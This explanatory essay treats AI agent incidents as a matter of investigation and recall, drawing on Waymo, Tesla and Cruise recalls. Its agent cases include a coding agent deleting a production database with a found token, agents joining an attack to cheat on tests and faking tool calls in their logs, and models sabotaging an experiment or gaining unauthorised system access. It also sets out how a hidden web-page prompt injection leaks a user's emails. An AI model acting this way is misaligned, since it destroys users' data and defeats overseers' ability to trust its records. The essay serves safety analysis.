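The agent may have changed as well. A developer can update the model, the system prompt or the scaffold without the user noticing, and may later withdraw the old version. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research faced this problem when they studied the Hugging Face breach, and had to rely on the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that they could not query the model responsible for most of the attack, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

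### Gaps and forgeries in the logs

Those records were unusually detailed. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text, plus 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had improvised. But the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times and no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. Carmakers must deal with a similar problem when a crash cuts the power to a car's data recorder.

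The investigators had two separate sources, so they could check how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent action that produced each one. From the matches, they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A regulator could check a developer's log against a bank's or cloud provider's records in the same way, if the companies used accurate clocks and common identifiers.

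About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. Driving software poses no comparable problem for a crash recorder. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, companies should keep the definitive copy of a log somewhere the agent cannot write to.

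Complete logs can also be too long for people to read. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents that searched the material and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

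### What reasoning text can establish

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and this text can give evidence of motive, which is hard to judge from commands alone. In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning indicated that agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on its tests. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may take a harmful action for benign reasons, and that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly found benign explanations.

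Reasoning text may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what influenced the output. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

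Those figures are for early 2025 models and may understate how useful reasoning text is for agents. Von Arx and Deng of METR argued later that year that the text can be highly informative despite such results. A model can use a one-line hint without mentioning it, but it has much more difficulty carrying out a complicated plan without working through it in text. The measured rate also depends on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026).

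An investigator has one trace to assess, and an average rate does not show whether that trace is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for judging traces individually. The reply the user sees is a poor substitute for the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download, diverges from their final answers.

Reasoning text is most reliable as evidence of what information the model had. If an agent wrote "this is the production database" before deleting it, the agent had the relevant fact, so missing information does not explain the deletion. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the agent lacked the fact. When the reasoning text states a motive, the investigator should treat it as a hypothesis and test it by replay.

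Investigators also need to know how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research which found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. If a model was trained this way, a trace that shows no cheating is weak evidence of good behaviour, and only the developer's training records would show that it was.

### The PocketOS deletion

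On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, within two days. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

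According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It searched for another credential and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway a single command deleting the storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

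Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest of the data. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that its backups disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, though Railway's design made the broadest kind the easiest to create. He also says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports his claim that the data survived, but Crane had gone more than 30 hours without knowing whether it could be recovered.

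The table applies the framework to the case.

| Candidate cause | Record that would confirm or exclude it | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| System: the agent's rules did not cover this action | Full system prompt and project rules | Only a quoted extract |
| System: Cursor's protection against destructive commands was off or failed | Cursor's version, settings and scaffold logs | No |
| System: the model tends to work around blocked credentials | Repeated replays, and Anthropic's training and test records | No |
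| Context: the token allowed deletion | Railway's record of the token's permissions | Railway confirmed the permission but did not publish the record |
| Context: Railway deleted the volume at once, with no undo | Railway's documentation and change log | Yes |
| Context: staging and live systems shared the volume | Project settings on the day | No |
| Context: the request was unclear, or a file contained a hidden instruction | User prompts and everything the model read | No |
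| Observation: the agent missed or never checked for signs that the data was live | Tool results before the deletion | No |
| Decision-making: the agent had that information and deleted the volume anyway | Tool results and earlier reasoning text | No |

The best-documented causes are at Railway, where the public evidence was enough to justify a repair. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a change log from 1 May, records that deletions through this route now take 48 hours to become final. There is much less evidence about the agent itself.

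Most of it comes from what Crane calls a confession. After the deletion, he asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane treats this as the agent speaking on the record. But the model generated the text afterwards, in answer to a question about a disaster, so it is closer to a driver's statement than to a recorder's data. A driver's statement can be wrong, as when the Tesla owner said her car had stopped before it hit a wall and the log showed that it had not.

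The reply also quotes one of the agent's rules, which forbids destructive "git" commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume does not involve it. The full prompt would help to show whether the agent ignored a rule that applied or the rules had a gap. Cursor or PocketOS could close a gap by rewriting a sentence, but an ignored rule would call for a block outside the model.

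The public got similar evidence after Replit's coding agent wiped a company database in July 2025. News coverage, including Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), prominently featured the agent's answers to its user's questions.

A database entry can leave out even more. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, and does not mention the token or the lack of an undo. Someone relying on it might try to fix the model and leave the same kind of powerful token in other companies' files.

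### How long to keep the logs

When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to store nothing by default for some approved customers.

Thirty days is a short time to keep logs that an investigation may need. If that period had applied to the PocketOS session, the log would have expired around 24 May unless someone had asked to keep it. NHTSA allows itself eight months for a preliminary evaluation alone. A regulator with similar timetables would notice a pattern only after the logs of the first incidents were gone. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but that requirement has not taken effect yet.

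Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period for logs, which companies would extend when an incident needs investigating. The default would be longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. They also suggest limiting which customers can have no logs stored. Another option would be to let those customers keep the logs themselves, which would preserve the evidence without the developer holding it.

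A car's recorder saves its data after a strong enough impact or an air bag deployment, without anyone filing a report. An agent's scaffold could likewise preserve the whole session whenever the agent deletes data, spends money or changes access rights. This would have saved the PocketOS log. It would miss harm from actions that look ordinary, such as a wrongly refused refund that the customer disputes months later, so those records would still depend on the default retention period.

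Text logs should be affordable to store, although companies give storage costs as one reason for short retention. Suppose an agent completes 10 million tasks a day and each produces 100,000 tokens of log, or about 400 kilobytes. The logs would total 4 terabytes a day, or about 1,460 terabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping a year of logs would cost about $30,000 a month. Screenshots and video would cost far more.

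### Privacy and trade secrets

Privacy is the better argument for deleting logs early. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 limits who may retrieve even a few seconds of driving data without the owner's permission. An agent's log can also contain messages from people who never agreed to have them stored.

Redaction can protect them in a published report, but it may remove evidence an investigator needs. In an attack through a malicious email, for example, the email's wording is the most important evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to encrypt the full log, record every access to it, and open it only to named investigators after a serious incident. A group within the IEEE, a professional engineering body, has proposed something similar for car recorders, with digital keys that allow access only to the owner and people with a legal right to the data.

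Trade secrets need a different solution because the developer wants to protect the system itself. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the company's premises, or giving them an interface that exposes some of the model's internal workings without providing a copy of the model. The Hugging Face investigation showed that on-site access is practical. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts that the company attested were unredacted, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report before publication.

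They still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to turn over evidence. In the PocketOS incident, such a regulator would have needed to request evidence from at least four companies, since Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself could each have held part of the record.

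## Software recalls and whether they work

Once a company or NHTSA has identified a safety defect, a recall is supposed to fix it in every affected car. That used to take a mechanic and a new part. Makers of automated cars now usually send new software over the air, and sometimes finish updating the cars before they file any paperwork. They can update a whole fleet within days, but finding out whether the new software fixed the defect takes much longer.

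### From the defect decision to the last repaired car

NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. PART 573* requires safety defects to be reported within five working days, a limit that is more than half a century old. The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead, according to Carter's *FMVSR INTERPRETATION* (1971), a letter from NHTSA.

In the "Part 573 report", the manufacturer gives the number of vehicles or units involved and the share it believes to be defective. It also describes the fault and the danger, gives a chronology of its decision, and explains the remedy. The manufacturer must also write to owners. The U.S. Code's *§ 30119. Notification procedures* requires the letter to describe the defect clearly, evaluate the risk and tell the owner how to get the repair. If the manufacturer cannot repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, the U.S. Code (2015) requires it to replace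 the vehicle or refund the price, less depreciation.

A manufacturer has further duties after it files a recall. In its letter *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), NHTSA reminded Waymo that it could not sell a defective unit before fixing it. Waymo also had to send NHTSA copies of its recall notices and eight consecutive quarterly status reports.

Those quarterly reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That number matters in an ordinary recall because many owners never bring their cars in. It is much less informative for a robotaxi company that owns all its cars and updates them remotely. Waymo has repeatedly told NHTSA that it had no owners to notify, and in two of its recalls every car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. A recall can therefore be 100% complete on the day it begins, even if the remedy doesn't work.

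### The argument over the word "recall"

In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars to update their FSD Beta software over the air, so no owner had to visit a dealer. Elon Musk complained that using the word "recall" for such an update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". Waymo makes the broader argument that the recall process does not suit software that a company improves continuously, as Wilson reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

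The word "recall" does mislead people. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes one Waymo recall as removing 3,067 robotaxis from the road, when Waymo had only updated their software. If the public thinks a recall means the cars are being taken away, a company may try to avoid the stigma by calling its next safety fix a routine improvement and not filing a recall.

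But a recall filing carries legal duties, whatever people call it. A company can release an ordinary update with a note about "bug fixes", or none, but in a Part 573 report it has to state what was wrong, which versions had the fault, when it found out and what it changed. The report also commits the company to a specific remedy, which NHTSA can check later. If the agency doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query.

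Congress or NHTSA could address the complaint by renaming software recalls "safety defect notices" and keeping every duty. That would not settle Waymo's broader point, because someone would still have to decide which of a company's many updates fix a safety defect and which only improve driving that was already good. Companies make that decision first, sometimes long after the update.

### Gates and chains

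In May 2025, Waymo recalled software that it had already replaced. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company's robotaxis had been driving into gates, chains strung across the road and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 and ten days later asked Waymo about seven such collisions. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16 collisions.

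Waymo says it had already noticed the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. It released the version it counts as the remedy on 7 November 2024 and had it on every car by 26 December. Its internal Safety Board decided on a recall on 1 May 2025. The company filed the recall on 12 May, four and a half months after the last of the 1,212 recalled vehicles had received the fix.

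The five-day deadline did not shorten that gap, because it starts only when the company itself determines that a safety defect exists. Waymo spent part of the time discussing with NHTSA how to compare the risk from automated vehicles with other risks. It wrote in the filing that it decided on the recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The report reached NHTSA on the seventh working day, even counting from the Safety Board's decision, but the agency did not object in its acknowledgement.

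The late filing probably endangered nobody, since the cars already had the new software, but it delayed the public record. Another robotaxi company with the same weakness could have learned from Waymo's description in November instead of May. Waymo claimed only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions. It gave no rate from before or after, so readers of the filing cannot tell whether the reduction was by half or by 99%.

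### The school-bus recall

The school-bus case was the first in which NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's fix. Waymo's explanation of the fault, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is unusually specific. Waymo had designed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, its software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

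That feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software began wrongly classifying the cars as blocking school buses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software that introduces the fault |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
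| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on too early |
| October | Engineers notice more such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation after a news report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
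| 10 December | Waymo files the recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

The first known event may be the Atlanta incident, since both happened on the same day, although the descriptions differ slightly. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

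This was fast for a car recall. Engineers found the cause within weeks, and Waymo did not wait for its next scheduled release to fix it. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said the updates had "meaningfully improved" its cars' performance, as Shepardson reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

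At that point the fix had been on the whole fleet for 18 days, including Thanksgiving. A week later The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials knew of at least three violations after 17 November. In January a Waymo passed another bus there after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The NTSB lists another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

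NHTSA replaced its original investigation with the recall query. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

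NHTSA's statement does not show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Nearly a year then passed before the query, including perhaps 35 weeks of school. Suppose there were 10 violations before the fix was complete and 15 after. Most violations would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's public summary withholds the total as confidential.

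Waymo's reply also has gaps. The eight months without a citation include the summer holiday, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to detect the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, so a spring with few or no citations there is real evidence of improvement. In Atlanta, however, reports depend on a bystander with a phone.

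If the violations did stop in March, the reason was probably a later change by Waymo or a change in conditions, rather than the November update. That would support NHTSA's suspicion that the recall remedy was inadequate when Waymo declared it complete.

The later incidents may also have had other causes. The recall covered one fault, in which the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus. The danger to children came from cars passing stopped buses for any reason, so a recall this narrow can fix its fault completely and still leave the hazard in place. For example, a wrong answer from a remote worker could also cause a car to pass a stopped bus. Waymo said the update included other improvements to its cars' behaviour around school buses, but it described only one fault.

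In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has researched self-driving safety for about 30 years, counts two failed fixes for Waymo's school-bus violations and asks how anyone can trust the next announcement that the problem is solved. He estimates very roughly that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Nobody outside the company can check that estimate without a public count of how many stopped school buses its cars encountered.

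### Restricting service before a fix exists

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo handled this problem differently, by restricting freeway driving until it had put better information about closures in place.

Even after that, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for active construction on 18 May. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June, it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

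When NHTSA acknowledged that recall, Waymo was still developing the remedy. It began installing new software on 16 June, started resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote workers more scope to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

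In November Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. California's DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing an imminent hazard to construction workers and others, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips nationwide. Waymo has no final fix yet for the freeway problem. The second recall, filed the same day, concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had already fixed with an update.

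The incidents listed in the November recall begin 14 weeks after freeway trips resumed. It is unclear whether they have the same causes as those in May, but they show that the June update did not make the cars reliable around closed lanes. They also show that a few months without listed incidents were weak evidence that it had.

A service restriction is the closest software equivalent to taking a car off the road. It narrows the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, so the company can protect people from a fault before understanding it. Waymo also restricted service in another 2026 recall, for cars that slowed and then drove into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA accepted this for the time being but required an amended report describing the final remedy.

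Restrictions work best when the dangerous condition is easy to avoid. A robotaxi can take a slower route around a freeway, but school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. A ban during loading hours would have stopped much of Waymo's morning and afternoon service near schools. Koopman suggests less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Waymo could have tried either while it checked the November update on the road.

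In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise paused driverless service everywhere. It then recalled 950 vehicles in November and changed the software so that a car would stay put after such a crash.

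Grounding the fleet removed the danger more surely than the software update could have, but it also meant that nobody learned from driverless service whether the update worked. Cruise returned to public roads only with people behind the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot but filed a recall in December 2023 to resolve the investigation. It could not take its customers' cars off the road, and the problem was partly in how drivers used Autopilot. The software update made driver warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on Autopilot's steering outside controlled-access highways, and could suspend use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

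NHTSA gave several reasons for doubting this remedy when it opened its recall query in April 2024. Cars that had received the update were still crashing, and the agency's first tests of updated cars raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates for related problems outside the recall. In May 2024, NHTSA told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars in which Autopilot was thought to have been on. The query was still open more than a year later.

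Twenty crashes among two million cars in under five months cannot show whether the update helped. Some crashes would have happened with Autopilot on even if the remedy had been excellent, and NHTSA had no reliable pre-recall rate for comparison. The opt-in setting is a more convincing objection because, regardless of the crash count, the safeguard cannot protect inattentive drivers who leave it off.

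The updates outside the recall raise the same difficulty as Waymo's improvements after November 2025. A company that keeps changing its software may well make it safer, but the recall report then describes a remedy the cars no longer use. Nobody can tell which change caused any drop in crashes, and if there is no drop, the company can always point to a newer version.

### How many clean encounters are enough

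Suppose cars with the old software failed to stay stopped for one school bus in 500. The company installs a fix, and the cars handle the next 300 buses without a mistake. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, since a fix that did nothing would have produced the same clean run more than half the time (0.998^300 is about 0.55).

The general rule comes from the same arithmetic. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* encounters without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a clean run that long would happen less than one time in 20.

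Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 500 therefore takes about 1,500 encounters without a failure, and considerably more if the cars fail even once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,370 | 3,880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 77,500 |

Ruling out the old rate shows only that the fix helped. The company or the regulator also has to decide how low the rate should be. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is sensible but perhaps not demanding, because so many people do it. A fleet that met 100 stopped buses a day would need 15 school days to rule out a rate of 1 in 500. It would need 300 school days, well over a school year, to rule out 1 in 10,000.

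The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If the company's monitoring catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*, and the company needs 3,000 apparently clean encounters instead of 1,500 to reach the same limit. Citations are a poor measure because they also miss failures, including the first known school-bus event.

The encounters also have to differ from one another. Driving past the same parked bus 1,500 times on a closed track gives little evidence of how the car will handle a bus half hidden by a truck, or one whose lights are hard to see against a low sun. Before a release, a company can replay recordings from its cars in simulation and test thousands of variations. The results depend on how realistic the simulated scenes are, and the simulation may leave out the remote worker who answers the car's queries.

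Software fixes for very rare events can only be tested with simulation and staged tests. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco, with the potential for serious injury, might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles with its old software. Ruling out those rates on the road would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash, and Cruise's cars had driven only about 5 million driverless miles. But the company could recreate the collision repeatedly and check that the car stayed still.

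### Regressions and changed conditions

A clean driving record is evidence only about the software version in use at the time. By Waymo's own account, the school-bus fault was a regression, meaning a change that breaks something that used to work. The company's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault. Those miles could not have shown how the new prediction method would interact with the old rule about priority vehicles.

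Koopman had asked whether the violations were an old problem that Waymo had missed or a new one that got through its testing. The filing supports the second possibility for this fault. The earlier mileage still has some value as evidence, since most of the software stays the same from one release to the next, but a change elsewhere in the software can make the vehicle handle school buses worse even if no engineer has touched the code for them.

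The usual defence is to turn each known failure into a test and run it on every later version. This catches a fault that returns in the same form. It might not have caught the school-bus fault in August, when nobody had yet seen a car mistake a waiting bus for one that the car was blocking.

Frequent releases also leave less evidence about each version. If 1,500 clean encounters are spread evenly over three versions, each version has only 500, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 167 but not 1 in 500. Pooling them is reasonable if the versions handle school buses alike. Only the company knows whether they do, so it would have to show the regulator what changed.

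The roads change as well. Waymo's first freeway measures followed incidents at closed ramps in Phoenix, and a month later its cars in the Bay Area entered a construction zone in a different way. Cars with a fix tested in Austin in May may encounter a different bus design in Atlanta, and will drive on darker mornings in December. The clean encounters should therefore come from the places and seasons where the cars will drive, with results reported separately for any condition that looks harder.

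None of Waymo's three Part 573 reports on gates, school buses and freeways gives the number of encounters or a failure rate before and after the fix. NHTSA could ask for both in the quarterly reports, which already run for two years. For the school-bus recall, Waymo would have reported how many stopped buses its cars met each quarter, how many they passed illegally, and which software they were running. By spring 2026, NHTSA would have had figures for the first full quarter after the fix, more than six months before it opened the recall query.

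## What a defect and a recall would mean for AI agents

When a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, investigators know what the car should have done, though they may disagree about the cause, because traffic law requires every driver to stop. No comparable set of rules exists for general-purpose AI agents. Before recalling one, a regulator would have to decide what counts as a defect, which agents have it and who can repair them.

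### What standard should an agent meet?

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to compare prices on several hotel websites. One page contains white text on a white background, invisible to people, that instructs any AI agent to send its user's recent emails to a certain address. The agent reads the page's underlying text, treats the instruction as part of its task and sends the emails. Security researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection.

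The easiest standard to apply is the developer's own published specification. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both say a model should treat instructions in a web page as information, not orders, so an agent that obeys them has plainly failed. But the developer can rewrite its specification, and some developers don't have one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. If the specification were the only test, the same leak could be a defect in one company's agent and not in another's, and a company could lower its legal risk by promising less.

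A second possible test is what a competent human assistant would have done. She would not have followed instructions on a hotel website to email her employer's correspondence to a stranger. The test is harder to apply when the deception is more convincing. Some competent people would fall for a well-faked message from their own IT department, and an agent that fell for it equally often would pass. But an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy of an agent can use it on all the others, so an agent that is fooled as often as a human assistant is more dangerous than the assistant.

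A regulator could also compare the agent with its competitors, as NHTSA did with Autopilot. Lynch and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a different failure. They tested 12 models 20 times each in a simulated AI lab, where each model played an agent that had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, while the other models together did so once in 220 runs. However, the researchers had refined the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they caution that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models.

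Comparing a model with its competitors also misses faults that the whole industry shares. In 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, nine of the other models interfered with the experiment without permission but told the team. Those models would look normal if they were judged only against each other.

The fourth standard weighs risks against benefits. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. For the hotel page, the alternative might be an agent that asks its user before sending anything to a new address. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in a leak, and the average leak costs $5,000. Leaks would then cost an average of 5 cents per task. If the agent had to ask in one task out of 50, and each answer took ten seconds of a worker's time, worth about 10 cents, the safeguard would cost 0.2 cents per task. Even if users clicked "yes"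 so carelessly that it stopped only one leak in ten, it would save 0.5 cents per task. Asking before each of 20 actions in every task would cost $2 per task, far more than the 5 cents lost to leaks.

Weighing risk against benefit should be the main test for a defect, because the other standards can supply evidence for it. A specification shows what the developer thought it could achieve, and a competitor's safer agent shows that a better design was feasible. The test is weak in that someone has to estimate the risks and benefits, and the developer has most of the data.

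Even if the developer blames the attacker, car regulation offers a precedent for treating the agent's vulnerability as a defect. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep. Malicious pages are a foreseeable part of the open web, so reading them is part of an agent's normal operation. But a regulator could not require agents to resist every attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around its safeguards. The same is probably true of hidden instructions, so if one successful attack were enough to prove a defect, every agent on the market would be defective.

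### Which agents have the defect?

A car recall covers a countable set of vehicles. Waymo, for example, could say that 3,067 cars had run the software with the school-bus fault. A regulator would learn much less about which agents have a defect from their model version. If a developer sells one model to 2,000 businesses, each may write its own system prompt and connect its own tools. An agent that only summarises public web pages can't leak anyone's emails, even if it runs the same model as one that can.

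The hotel-page leak can happen only if an agent reads pages that strangers can edit, has access to private data, and can send data out without approval. A recall notice could therefore cover every agent that runs certain versions of the model and meets those conditions. A developer that hosts the model can often identify the customers running these agents, because their software sends the model a description of the available tools with each request. The developer would still have to ask them whether a person approves outgoing messages.

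Takata's air bag inflators, which could explode and throw metal at a car's occupants, are a partial precedent for a defect in an AI model that many companies use. Nineteen carmakers had to recall vehicles containing the inflators, and each knew which of its car models had them. But an AI model's danger depends more than an inflator's does on what the buyer connects to it.

For a leak like this, Ezell and colleagues suggest filtering the agent's inputs better and blocking known malicious websites as complementary repairs. The table extends the idea of repair to the whole agent.

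| Part | Who usually controls it | Possible repair | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Train it to ignore orders in web pages | May not work on new wording |
| Scaffold | Developer or another software company | Scan pages for hidden instructions | Scanners miss some attacks |
| System prompt | Deployer, or developer for its own products | Forbid sending data to addresses found online | The agent may not comply |
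| Tools and permissions | Deployer or tool provider | Require approval for new addresses | Slows the user down |
| Web page | Website owner or browsing-tool provider | Delete or block the page | The attacker can use another page |

The number of affected agents also depends on which cause is given in the filing. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

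A recall would cover one test environment if the defect is the misconfiguration, but could cover every deployment of those models if the defect is their willingness to do harm. A company that describes its own defect has a reason to prefer the narrower description, so a regulator would need the power to challenge it.

### Remedies and their side effects

The table gives rough times for a hosted model, meaning one that runs on servers the developer controls.

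| Remedy | Speed | Who gets it | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Hours | Users of products with that prompt | Behaviour in unrelated tasks |
| Restricted tools | Hours | Everyone who uses the tool | Legitimate work that needs it |
| Rollback | About a day | Users of the faulty version | Improvements and security fixes in that version |
| Retraining | Days to months | Customers who move to the new version | Other learned behaviour |
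| Notice to deployers | A day to send | Deployers who read it and act | Nothing directly |
| Withdrawal | Hours | All users of the hosted model | Every business that relies on it |

Restricting an agent's tools is the most dependable quick remedy because ordinary software can enforce the limit whatever the model produces. If the email tool blocks new addresses, a hidden instruction can't make the agent send mail to one. Changing the system prompt is less dependable because the model still has to interpret the new text. It can also cause new problems, as when xAI's change made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations.

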